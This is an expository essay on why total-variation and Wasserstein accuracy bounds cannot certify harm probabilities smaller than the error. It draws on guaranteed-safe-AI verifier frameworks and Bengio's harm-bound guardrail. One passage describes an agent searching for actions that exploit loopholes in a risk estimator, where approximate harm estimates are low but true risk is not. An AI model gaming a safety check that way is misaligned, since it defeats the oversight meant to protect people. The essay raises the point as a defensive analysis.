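# Why total-variation and Wasserstein accuracy say nothing about probabilities smaller than the error

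## Small harm probabilities and what approximate inference promises about them

Approximate inference is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with probability distributions too difficult to compute exactly. Its methods draw samples from a second distribution, which should be close to the exact one. A forecast that is off by a tenth of a percentage point is still good enough for most purposes, but a safety claim about a rare event may involve a probability far smaller than that.

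*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme for AI systems with quantitative guarantees. The scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier has to show that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

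A world model learned from data is usually a large set of candidate theories rather than a single model. Each theory has a weight that depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. These weights form the Bayesian posterior, and together with the theories' predictions they give an exact distribution over outcomes, called the target, π. The harm event E is the set of outcomes that violate the specification, and the verifier must show that π(E), the probability of harm, is below an acceptable threshold τ. A certificate is a proved upper bound on π(E), while an estimate is a number that is only likely to be near π(E).

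### Why the threshold is small

The best-known figure comes from aviation. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on aircraft systems from the FAA, the US regulator, a catastrophic failure condition (one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane) has to be "extremely improbable", with an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. Engineers calculate this average by dividing the number of times they predict the failure will occur over the operating life of all airplanes of the type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. The failure should be so rare that nobody anticipates it even once in the life of the fleet. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, if a type flies 100 million hours in total, the expected number of such failures is 0.1. The FAA considers the analysis behind such numbers too uncertain to rely on them alone.

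ARIA, the British research agency that funds the Safeguarded AI programme, has named passenger aviation and nuclear power as the standard for the guarantees it wants for AI. The more actions a system takes, the smaller τ has to be to meet that standard. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) simulates an agent that takes up to 25 actions in an episode, and notes that a harm probability of 0.1 per action would give a probability of about 0.93 of harm over the episode. For a system that takes a million actions, keeping the total risk under one in a hundred requires a harm probability of roughly 10⁻⁸ per action.

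### Drawing from q instead of π

The posterior weight of a theory is its prior weight times the probability it gives to the data, divided by the sum of the same product over all theories. That sum is hard to compute when there are many theories. In the simulation by Bengio and colleagues, a theory is a string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 theories and a computer can add them up. With strings of a hundred bits there would be about 10³⁰, and a realistic theory is more like a computer program or a causal diagram than a string of bits.

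Dalrymple and colleagues accept that exact Bayesian induction is usually intractable and hope to approximate it in two ways. One is to train a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their posterior weight. The other is sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of candidate theories, reweights them as data arrive, and copies those with high weights. They expect the network to converge to the true posterior as its size or training time increases, and sequential Monte Carlo converges as the number of parallel samples grows.

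At any finite budget, though, the draws come from an output distribution q rather than from π. This introduces two errors. The first is the sampling error in estimating q(E), which shrinks with more draws. The second is the gap between q(E) and π(E), which stays the same however many draws one takes from the same q. Relating q(E) to π(E) therefore requires a separate argument, even if q(E) is known exactly.

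### Additive and relative error

That argument must start from a bound on how far q is from π, which can be additive or relative. An additive bound limits the difference, so that |π(E) − q(E)| ≤ ε, with the same ε for common and rare events. A relative bound limits the ratio, so that π(E) ≤ K·q(E).

Suppose q gives an event E probability 0.30 and the true probability π(E) is 0.301. The additive error is 0.001, which rarely matters. If q instead gives E probability 0 and the true probability is 0.001, the additive error is the same, but an event that should occur about once in a thousand trials never occurs under q. The ratio π(E)/q(E) is about 1.003 in the first case and infinite in the second.

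With an additive error bound, the most a verifier can certify is π(E) ≤ q(E) + ε. This upper bound is never below ε, even if q(E) is zero, so with ε = 0.001 it cannot meet a threshold of 10⁻⁶. With a relative bound and K = 2, the verifier can certify π(E) ≤ 2q(E), so it is enough to show that q(E) is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, although a few thousand draws cannot show this. The most common guarantee for a sampler is an additive bound on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

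The FAA's tolerance is a ratio. Its guidance treats a calculated catastrophic failure rate of up to three times the 10⁻⁹ limit as still "on the order of" the limit. An additive tolerance of 0.001 would allow a failure rate a million times the limit.

A relative bound has to hold for every event one might care about, and there are a great many events. The density ratio reduces the problem to single outcomes. It is the weight that π gives to an outcome divided by the weight that q gives to it. Here is an example with three outcomes:

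| Outcome | π | q | π − q | Density ratio π/q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No incident | 0.900 | 0.90000 | 0 | 1 |
| Near miss | 0.099 | 0.09999 | −0.00099 | 0.99 |
| Harm | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00099 | 100 |

The probabilities of any event under π and q differ by at most 0.00099, so q is an acceptable approximation by an additive standard of 0.001. But the density ratio π/q at the harm outcome is 100. Ten thousand draws from q will include no harmful outcomes about nine times in ten, whereas the same number of draws from π will include about ten on average.

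A bound on the density ratio at each outcome extends to events because π(E) can be written as a sum, over the outcomes in E, of the density ratio times the weight under q. If the ratio is at most K at every outcome in E, then π(E) is at most K·q(E), which is the relative bound. For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum and the density ratio is written dπ/dq. If q gives zero weight to a harmful outcome that has positive weight under π, the ratio there is infinite and no finite K bounds it.

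### What a verifier has to deliver

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of what they produce, from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated searches that exploit the system's internal states. Probabilistic inference starts at level 6, which requires asymptotic convergence, meaning that an evaluation that ran forever would eventually cover every possible input. Level 7 adds a search that starts where problems seem most likely. Level 8 also requires a non-asymptotic convergence bound, a formula for how much of the state space the evaluation has covered at a given time, so that one can stop and know how much is left. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which means the true probability is no higher than the reported value. Level 10 adds a proof of that bound short enough for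 people to read and check.

They hold that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10, but their definition of guaranteed safe AI also admits an estimated upper bound that converges only in the limit. Asymptotic convergence is of little use by itself, because a method whose additive error stays at one half for the first 10³⁰ steps and then drops to zero also has it. The convergence they describe for neural samplers and sequential Monte Carlo is asymptotic (level 6), so either method would need a further theorem before a level-8 verifier could use it.

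The boundary between level 8 and level 9 is less clear. If a level-8 verifier has a proved bound ε on its additive error when it stops, then q(E) + ε is a sound upper bound on π(E), and the verifier already meets the literal definition of level 9. But the bound isn't useful until ε is below τ. In the formal version of the scheme, the verifier returns a set of values between 0 and 1, and the system passes if that set lies within a permissible range. If the permissible range is 0 to 10⁻⁶ and the verifier returns the interval from 0 to q(E) + 0.001, no system passes, however safe.

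So an additive bound does not let a dangerous system pass as safe, provided that people add the error to q(E). The danger comes when they skip this step and trust a tiny q(E) because they treat the convergence bound as a general guarantee of quality.

Coverage of the state space has the same problem. If the uncovered part may carry up to 0.001 of the probability under π, all of E may lie inside it. If coverage counts states and ignores their probability, it implies nothing about π(E). A level-8 figure describes how far the method has got. One can convert it into a useful level-9 figure, which describes the failure itself, if the leftover error is smaller than τ, or if the bound is on a ratio and q(E) is small enough.

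Errors in the world model also seem to limit what anyone should claim about the real world from a bound on π(E). Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps relative to the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a single step and ε = 0.001, this leaves a possible risk of one in a thousand that better sampling cannot remove. This error is additive, and it isn't a reason to tolerate a second error of the same size from the inference. Some of the doubt about the model can also go into the posterior, as further theories with their own predictions of harm, and then it is part of π(E) and the verifier has to deal with it.

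ARIA's programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, has since shifted its emphasis towards proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) gave the machine-learning part of the programme the new objective of developing AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities with respect to a world model. A year later ARIA cancelled that part. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect general frontier models to gain many of the intended capabilities by default. His successor, Ammann, wrote the programme's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), which moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification. A specification can still be an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. The evidence is now a certificate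 that AI may find by any means, as long as a small trusted program can check it.

This is level-9 work. When the search for a certificate succeeds, the accuracy of a sampler no longer matters. It is less clear how much this work helps when π is a posterior over theories whose weights nobody can sum.

### A harm bound that needs the exact posterior

Bengio and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) work on that case. They bound the harm probability under the true theory, which nobody knows, whereas π(E) is the average over all theories. The average can be misleading. If a theory with posterior weight 0.01 predicts certain harm and all the others predict none, the average is 0.01, but harm is certain if that theory is true. They therefore look among the plausible theories for the one that predicts the most harm.

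When the data are independent draws from a fixed source, they show that this works after enough observations, without a figure for how many are enough. The theory to use is the one with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Their more realistic result allows data that depend on earlier events:

1. Rank the theories by posterior weight.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
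3. Take the highest harm probability that any kept theory predicts.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this highest value is never below the true harm probability. This is because the posterior weight of the true theory has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior weight, and as long as it doesn't, the true theory is not excluded.

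The theorem assumes a countable set of theories that includes the true one, with positive prior weight. It also assumes exact posterior weights. The paper uses q for a learned estimate of the posterior, but the result includes no bound on q's error. An additive error in the weights could invalidate the guarantee. If the true theory has prior weight 0.02 and δ is 0.05, then α must be below 0.001, and the kept set may have to include the true theory when its posterior weight is only about 0.001. A sampler with an additive error of 0.001 may give that theory no weight, which removes it from the set. The highest harm probability among the remaining theories is then not guaranteed to bound the harm probability under the true theory.

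The argument still holds if the relative error is bounded. If the true posterior weight of every theory is at most K times its weight under q, the true theory keeps at least 1/K of the weight that the proof relies on, and dividing α by K keeps it in the set. The smaller α makes the set larger and the bound more pessimistic, sometimes by a lot. In the simulation, where the agent repeatedly chooses among ten options that may each "explode" if the payoff is too large, the safety check rejected almost every action when α was close to zero. Bengio and colleagues also warn that approximating the kept set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

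*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's shorter account for general readers, makes a level-6 promise that the estimates converge to the true posterior with more computing power, so the safety bounds could get tighter as machines get stronger. The simulations were small enough to calculate exactly, so they did not test the effect of approximation error, which Bengio lists among the open questions. He asks how to correct conservatively for the mistakes of a learned predictor, and how to make sure that the agent proposing the actions has not found loopholes in the risk estimator.

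The loophole problem makes additive error worse than the three-outcome table suggests, because the table fixes the harm event in advance. An agent that tries many actions until one passes the check is choosing the event, and it will tend to choose actions for which q(E) is low but π(E) is not. A small additive error allows many such actions, and good accuracy on typical actions does not protect against an agent that searches for the exceptions.

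## Total variation: why an event rarer than the error is left undetermined

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give three equivalent definitions of the total variation distance (TV) between q and π:

- TV is the largest difference |π(A) − q(A)| over all events A.
- If one can list the outcomes, TV is half the sum of |π(x) − q(x)| over all of them, which is half of what mathematicians call the L1 distance.
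- TV is the smallest possible probability that X and Y differ, where X is a draw from π, Y is a draw from q, and one is free to choose how the two draws depend on each other. Such a joint arrangement is a coupling.

The earlier example with three outcomes shows why these definitions agree. There, π gives harm 0.00099 more probability than q does, and gives a near miss 0.00099 less. Harm is the only outcome more likely under π than under q, so it is the event with the largest difference, and the first definition gives 0.00099. Both distributions sum to one, so the total surplus equals the total deficit, and half their sum is again 0.00099. In a coupling, the probability that X and Y both equal a given outcome is at most the smaller of that outcome's two probabilities. These smaller probabilities add up to 0.99901, so X and Y differ with probability at least 0.00099. The best coupling reaches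 this minimum, and when X and Y differ in it, X is a harm and Y is a near miss.

Gibbs and Su warn that some authors define TV as twice this value. The factor of two doesn't affect anything below, but anyone who adds a published error to q(E) needs to know which definition the publication uses.

### The interval for π(E)

Suppose a sampler comes with a proof that TV ≤ ε. Applying the first definition to the harm event gives

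max(0, q(E) − ε) ≤ π(E) ≤ q(E) + ε.

If q(E) + ε is at most τ, the system provably meets the threshold. If q(E) − ε is above τ, it provably exceeds it. Anywhere in between, the question stays open. For ε = 10⁻³ this works out as follows:

| q(E) | Range for π(E) | Threshold τ = 10⁻² | Threshold τ = 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 0.001 | met | open |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 0.0010001 | met | open |
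| 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.003 | met | exceeded |
| 0.0095 | 0.0085 to 0.0105 | open | exceeded |
| 0.02 | 0.019 to 0.021 | exceeded | exceeded |

With τ = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee can show that a system is too dangerous but never that it is safe enough. TV accuracy still gives some information about an event rarer than the error, because the guarantee can certify thresholds above ε (and a threshold of exactly ε if q(E) = 0).

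### Why nothing better follows

One might hope that a cleverer argument could get more out of the same guarantee. Two constructions rule this out.

A sampler can draw from a target π that gives the harmful event E a probability of 10⁻³, and redraw whenever the outcome is harmful. Its distribution q is π conditioned on E not happening, so q(E) = 0. Outside E, q gives every outcome slightly more weight than π does (by a factor of 1/0.999), so the TV distance is exactly π(E) − q(E) = 10⁻³. This sampler satisfies its guarantee and never produces a harmful outcome, even though the true probability of harm is a thousand times the threshold of 10⁻⁶.

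More draws from q do not expose the problem, and even exact draws from π would do so slowly. A batch of 100 draws from π contains no harm about nine times in ten, and such a batch has exactly the same distribution as a batch from q.

Real samplers can produce something close to this q. Many are Markov chains, which move randomly from one outcome to the next and approach π in the long run. If such a chain starts outside E, samples the other outcomes well and has not yet entered E, its draws will look a lot like draws from π with E removed.

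A verifier, by contrast, has q and must consider every target compatible with it. Suppose q(E) = 10⁻⁷, well below the threshold. Moving 10⁻³ of probability from outcomes outside E to one outcome inside E gives a distribution at a TV of exactly 10⁻³ from q, under which harm has probability 0.0010001. The true target could be this distribution or q itself, under which harm has probability 10⁻⁷. Any method that uses only q and ε must return the same answer in both cases, so it can't certify an upper bound on the probability of harm below 0.0010001.

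The same construction works for any q(E) up to 1 − ε, so the upper bound q(E) + ε is the best possible. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) shows more generally that, among all distributions within total-variation distance δ of a given one, the expected payoff is lowest when the probability of the worst outcome rises by the full δ.

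*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making under an uncertain distribution, relates TV to an older model by the statistician Huber, in which a fraction r of the data comes from an arbitrary contaminating distribution. The contaminated distribution is then within TV r of the original. So a TV error of 10⁻³ allows one outcome in a thousand to come from any distribution, including one under which E always occurs.

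The survey also notes that most of the literature considers only distributions that give zero probability to every event that has zero probability under the central distribution. If we knew that π was related to q in this way, q(E) = 0 would imply π(E) = 0. This helps very little in practice, because if q(E) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the full 10⁻³ of probability can still move onto E.

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2022), in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*, give an example in which the ratio between two distributions is enormous even though both are positive almost everywhere that matters. The version here swaps the roles of their two distributions, which doesn't change the TV because TV is symmetric. Let q be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Let π put probability 10⁻³ on a subinterval E of width 10⁻³ × e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and spread the rest evenly over the remainder. The TV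 is just under 10⁻³. If E is the harm event, q(E) is about 10⁻⁴³⁷ and π(E) is 10⁻³, so the density ratio on E is e¹⁰⁰⁰. Narrowing E makes the ratio larger without raising the TV above 10⁻³, so no bound on TV above zero implies any bound on the density ratio.

### Real errors are rarely this bad

Real samplers don't concentrate all of their error on one event, and the typical case is much better than the worst one. Suppose π gives each of a million outcomes probability 10⁻⁶, and the TV is 10⁻³. The differences |π(x) − q(x)| then add up to 0.002, which averages 2 × 10⁻⁹ per outcome, or 0.2% of the outcome's probability. At most 1,000 of the million outcomes can have zero probability under q, because the amounts by which q falls short of π add up to only 10⁻³. An outcome picked at random therefore has at most a one in a thousand chance of being one of these.

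But nobody picks the harm event at random, and there is some reason to think that rare events have disproportionately large relative errors. Wright and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness*, point out that experts typically misjudge small probabilities most. Small probabilities are also hard to estimate from data, since a training set contains very few of the relevant events. Wright and Smith are writing about models built from expert judgement or data, but I expect much the same of any sampler that learns from examples.

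A certificate could rely on the typical case only with a theorem about where the error lies, and that theorem would be a stronger guarantee than a TV bound.

### Total variation and bounded utilities

Wright and Smith also argue for using TV. They work with Bayesian networks, graphs in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that influence it. Analysts often measure the effect of errors in these tables using logarithms or ratios of probabilities. Wright and Smith object that such measures depend heavily on small probabilities, which usually matter little for the decision. Expected utility does matter for the decision, and if the utility is bounded, an error changes its expected value by at most a fixed multiple of the TV. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (Leonelli, Smith and Wright, 2024) repeats the argument for risk management.

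Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, go further and hold that closeness in TV should be the standard criterion when the aim is to make informed decisions. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and TV ≤ ε, choosing the best decision under q instead of the best under π loses at most 2ε of expected utility. This is because switching between π and q changes the expected utility of any decision by at most ε, so the decision that looks best under q may be overrated by up to ε, and the truly best one underrated by up to ε.

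The theorem limits the loss in expected utility to 2ε times the range of utilities, and a catastrophic outcome makes that range large. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 0.5 and causes a loss of 1,000 if E happens, while declining to act is worth 0. If q(E) = 0, the action has an expected utility of 0.5 under q. If π(E) = 0.001, its expected utility under π is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so acting is the wrong decision. Utilities here span 1,000, so with ε = 10⁻³ the theorem allows a loss of 2, four times the benefit at stake.

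The standard counterexample for averages has the same form. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) considers a distribution that puts probability 1/n on the value n and the rest on 0. Its TV distance from a distribution that always gives 0 is ε = 1/n, which goes to 0 as n grows, but its mean is always 1. If the value is a loss, the rare event has a loss of 1/ε, so the expected loss stays at 1 instead of approaching 0.

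In the action example, acting is worthwhile only if π(E) is below 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005. This ratio of benefit to loss is the threshold τ, and TV accuracy of ε doesn't settle the decision because ε is larger than τ. A threshold of 10⁻⁶ means the harm is a million times as large as the benefit. The case for TV therefore holds when no outcome is that much worse than the others, and Jewson and colleagues themselves exempt situations with unbounded losses, such as gambling.

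Bounding the utility does not help by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues require safety specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy one completely and has no pressure to optimise further. A utility of 0 if E happens and 1 otherwise is bounded, and its expected value is 1 − π(E). The theorem therefore gives the same interval for π(E) as before, with error ε.

One of Wright and Smith's examples shows how TV ranks errors. Two sets of experts estimate the probabilities that trees are good, damaged or dead under various combinations of drought and rainfall. For average rainfall in a drought, one table gives 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 and the other gives 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, for a TV of 0.10. For high rainfall without drought, one table gives dead trees a probability of 0.01 and the other gives 0, for a TV of only 0.01. This ranking is sensible for a model of fish abundance, but if a dead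 tree were the harm event, the difference between 0.01 and 0 would be the one that mattered.

A more direct reply is to make ε smaller. This works in principle, since a sampler with ε = 10⁻⁷ would certify a threshold of 10⁻⁶ whenever q(E) is at most 9 × 10⁻⁷. The remaining question is how much computation the smaller error requires.

### Errors over many steps

The relevant error is for the whole episode, and it can be much larger than the error per step. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula (1 − ε)ⁿ is about a world model that may be wrong at each step, but the same arithmetic applies to a sampler that generates an episode one step at a time. Suppose that at every step, whatever happened before, q's distribution for the next state is within TV ε of π's. By the coupling definition, we can then draw an episode from q and one from π jointly so that, if they have agreed so far, they agree at the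 next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They agree at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the TV between whole episodes is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.37. Even if no episode from q contains harm, the guarantee allows harm in up to about 63% of episodes under π. This worst case occurs when each step under π causes harm with probability 10⁻⁴ and no step under q does, which makes the probability of harm over the episode exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the total error below 10⁻⁶ over 10,000 steps, this bound requires a per-step error of about 10⁻¹⁰. Relative errors also accumulate, but they multiply the probability of harm instead of adding to it.

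Computer scientists have studied the same problem for pairs of probabilistic systems whose steps match up to an error of ε. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) derives a tight upper bound on the distance between the sequences that two such systems produce. It also shows that under another definition of a match in the literature, the error in the probability of reaching a given state can go to 1 in two steps, however small ε is.

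The total also depends on how long episodes actually last. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024), at each step the bound on the probability of reaching a state grows by ε times the probability that the system is still running, which adds up to ε times the expected number of steps. If episodes may last 10,000 steps but end after 50 on average, an ε of 10⁻⁴ adds at most 0.005 rather than 0.63. But 0.005 is still 5,000 times a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

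Errors can also shrink as they pass from one step to the next. Wright and Smith define the diameter of a conditional probability table as the largest TV between any two of its rows, and show that the error in the output is at most the diameter times the error in the input. In their tree example, two experts' distributions over drought and rainfall differ by 0.125 and the table has a diameter of 0.7, so their distributions over tree condition differ by at most 0.0875 (the actual difference is 0.0555). If every step shrinks the earlier error to 0.7 of its size and adds a new error of 10⁻⁴, the error in the state at any one time never exceeds 10⁻⁴/0.3, about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴.

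This works because the influence of earlier states on later ones gradually fades, but it hardly fades for a record of whether harm has ever occurred. A positive record stays positive, and a negative one has only a tiny chance of turning positive at the next step. The two rows of the record's transition table are therefore almost as far apart as they can be, so the diameter is close to 1 and the errors add up over the episode with almost no fading.

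## Wasserstein distance: why it bounds averages and not the probability of an event

Theorists often prove that a sampler is accurate in Wasserstein distance, which depends on both how much probability has to move and how far. In a continuous space, this tends to be easier than bounding TV distance. A coupling argument for TV requires two copies of the sampler to land on exactly the same point, whereas Gibbs and Su note that the copies only need to come close for a Wasserstein bound.

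### Transport and averages

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares the two distributions to two piles of sand. A coupling of a draw X from π with a draw Y from q is then a plan for reshaping one pile into the other, and d(X, Y) is the distance a grain travels. There is a whole family of Wasserstein distances:

- W₁ is the average distance travelled under the best plan, the smallest possible value of E[d(X, Y)].
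- W_p, for p ≥ 1, is the smallest possible value of (E[d(X, Y)^p])^(1/p). A larger p penalises long journeys more.
- W_∞ is the smallest distance such that, under some plan, no grain travels further.

W_p never falls as p grows, so a bound on W₂ also holds for W₁, and a bound on W_∞ holds for every W_p. Unlike TV, these distances have a unit. An error of 0.001 kilometres is the same as an error of 1 metre, so the number means little until one compares it with the distance between safe and harmful outcomes.

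The dual definition of W₁ is the largest difference E_π[f] − E_q[f] over all functions f that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. In the sand picture, f is the price a contractor sets at each place, buying the sand where it lies and selling it back where it is needed. Nobody will accept the offer if the markup on some route exceeds the cost of moving the sand themselves, and W₁ is the most the contractor can earn under this constraint. It is easy to show that the difference is never more than W₁. For any such f, f(X) − f(Y) is at most d(X, Y) for every pair, and averaging over the best plan gives E_π[f] − E_q[f] ≤ W₁.

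So W₁ bounds the error in the average of any function that changes slowly enough. The probability of an event is the average of its indicator function, which equals 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere. But this function jumps at the edge of the event, so the dual gives no bound on the error in the probability.

In the extreme case, q puts all its probability on 0 and π puts all of it on some ε > 0. Every Wasserstein distance between them is ε, including W_∞, but the event x > 0 has probability 0 under q and 1 under π, however small ε is. Rounding has a similar effect. If a sampler draws perfectly from a normal distribution and then rounds to three decimal places, no draw moves by more than 0.0005, yet the TV distance from the normal distribution is 1, because the normal distribution gives the set of rounded values probability zero.

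### The bound with a margin

A Wasserstein bound does limit π(E) if one compares it with the probability under q of a larger event. Let "E enlarged by r" be the set of all outcomes within distance r of E. Take the best plan for W_p, and suppose X lands in E. Either Y is within r of X, so that Y is in E enlarged by r, or the two are more than r apart. The first case has probability at most q(E enlarged by r). If the second has probability m, those journeys alone contribute at least m·r^p to the average of d(X, Y)^p, which is W_p^p in total, so m is at most (W_p/r)^p. Together,

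π(E) ≤ q(E enlarged by r) + (W_p/r)^p.

With W_∞ the second case disappears, because no journey is longer than W_∞:

π(E) ≤ q(E enlarged by W_∞).

The second term limits how much probability can lie far away. With an error of 10⁻³ and a distance of 10, it is 10⁻⁴ for W₁ and 10⁻⁸ for W₂. Reducing it to 10⁻⁶ at the same error requires a distance of 1,000 for W₁ but only 1 for W₂.

The additive term can be dropped for all events only if W_∞ is at most r, so it is not an artefact of a crude proof. By Strassen's theorem, which *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (2014) states in full, π(A) ≤ q(A enlarged by r) + α holds for every event A exactly when some coupling keeps X and Y within r of each other with probability at least 1 − α. *Irregularity of distribution in Wasserstein distance* (2019) gives W_∞ as the smallest r for which the inequality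 holds without the α, that is, π(A) ≤ q(A enlarged by r) for every A.

### The exact worst case

For a particular event, Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, work out the largest value of π(E) that a given transport error allows. Imagine an adversary who starts from q and has a budget δ of probability times distance. The cheapest way to make E more likely is to take the outcomes closest to E and move each one just inside, then go further out until the budget is spent. If the adversary gets as far as distance u, the worst case is

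largest π(E) = q(E enlarged by u),

where u solves the equation "average under q of the distance to E, counting only outcomes within u of E, equals δ". For W_p, one replaces the distance by its p-th power and δ by δ^p. The formula assumes that E includes its own boundary and that q has no lump of probability at exactly distance u.

Suppose q is the standard normal distribution, E is the event x ≥ 6, and another distribution is at Wasserstein distance W₁ = 10⁻³ from q. Then q(E) is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The way to make E most probable is to move all of q's mass between some point b and 6 to 6. The resulting distance from q is very nearly 6·q(x ≥ b) minus the normal density at b, which reaches 10⁻³ at b = 3.34. The largest probability the other distribution can give E is therefore q(x ≥ 3.34), about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. The margin inequality gives a bound close to this, 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, with the best choice of r,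 about 2.1.

The same calculation for the other distances, each with an error of 10⁻³, gives:

| Bound of 10⁻³ on | Largest possible π(x ≥ 6) | Multiple of q(x ≥ 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TV | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | about 1,000,000 |
| W₁ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 420,000 |
| W₂ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | about 900 |
| W_∞ | 9.93 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.006 |

With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the W₂ bound is just good enough here, and the W₁ bound is much too weak. As with TV, most errors of this size change the probability much less than the worst one does. If π is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.001, its W₂ distance from q is also 10⁻³, and π(x ≥ 6) is only 4% higher than q(x ≥ 6). But its W_∞ distance from q is infinite, because probability further from the mean has to move further, without limit. A slight error in the spread would therefore make the W_∞ bound useless, although it is the only bound in the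 table that keeps the error small.

For events further out, the worst-case probability depends mainly on the size of the error and the distance to the event, and hardly on q. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, consider a standard normal q and a convex event at distance R from the origin. As R grows, the event's probability under q falls roughly like e^(−R²/2), but they prove that the worst case under a W₂ error of δ eventually falls no faster than δ²/R². Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, find the corresponding result for W₁ when q has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls only as a power of x. To leading order, the worst case is then δ/x for large x, whatever the power. With δ = 10⁻³ and x = 100, this is about 10⁻⁵,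 whether the event's probability under q is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹².

### Means, covariances and smooth harm probabilities

None of this makes Wasserstein bounds useless, because much of statistics is about averages. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, use them to check variational inference, which replaces the posterior by the closest member of a simple family, such as the normal distributions. People usually report a mean and some measure of spread from the result. If W₂ is at most ε, Huggins and colleagues show that

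- the means differ by at most ε,
- the standard deviation of each component differs by at most ε,
- the covariance matrices differ by less than 2ε(S + ε), where S² is the size (the largest eigenvalue) of the smaller covariance matrix.

For the means, a bound on W₁ is enough. With S = 1 and ε = 10⁻³, the covariances are accurate to about 0.002.

Variational methods usually minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of the logarithm of the density ratio, but a small divergence alone does not guarantee an accurate variance. Huggins and colleagues construct examples in which the posterior's variance is larger than the approximation's by an arbitrarily large factor, while the divergence stays below 0.12. They also derive a Wasserstein bound that is practical to compute.

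These are good reasons to want a Wasserstein bound for reporting a mean, but they don't apply to rare events. In the W₁ worst case above, π has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 1.005, compared with 0 and 1 for q, and most statisticians would call q an excellent approximation. Yet the event x ≥ 6 is about 420,000 times more likely under π than under q.

A bound on averages does apply directly to harm in one case, when the probability of harm is itself the average of a smooth function. Suppose the sampler draws a parameter θ from the posterior, and the world model with parameter θ gives harm a probability h(θ). Then π(E) is the average of h under the posterior, and h may be smooth even though the indicator of E is not. If h changes by at most L per unit of θ, the dual gives |π(E) − q(E)| ≤ L·W₁. With L = 10⁻⁴ and W₁ = 10⁻³, the error is at most 10⁻⁷, small enough for a threshold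 of 10⁻⁶.

L has to hold over the whole parameter space. If harm is impossible at one parameter value and certain at another, L is at least one divided by the distance between them. To get L·W₁ down to 10⁻⁶ with W₁ = 10⁻³, the two values must be at least 1,000 units apart. So the bound is useful when every theory in the model predicts a low probability of harm, or when the dangerous theories are very far from the others. It helps much less when a modest change in a parameter separates a dangerous theory from a safe one, which seems like the case to worry about.

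### Can a safety specification include the margin?

An engineer might argue that the definition of harm should include a safety margin. We would then check the probability under q that a vehicle comes within half a metre of a pedestrian, instead of the probability that it hits one.

A bound on W_∞ does bound the probability of an event, with no additive error term. If W_∞ is at most half a metre, the probability of a collision under π is at most the probability under q of coming within half a metre. However, this enlarged event is more likely than the collision itself. In the normal example, a margin of 1 raises the probability to be checked from 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and a margin of 2 raises it to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which exceeds a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

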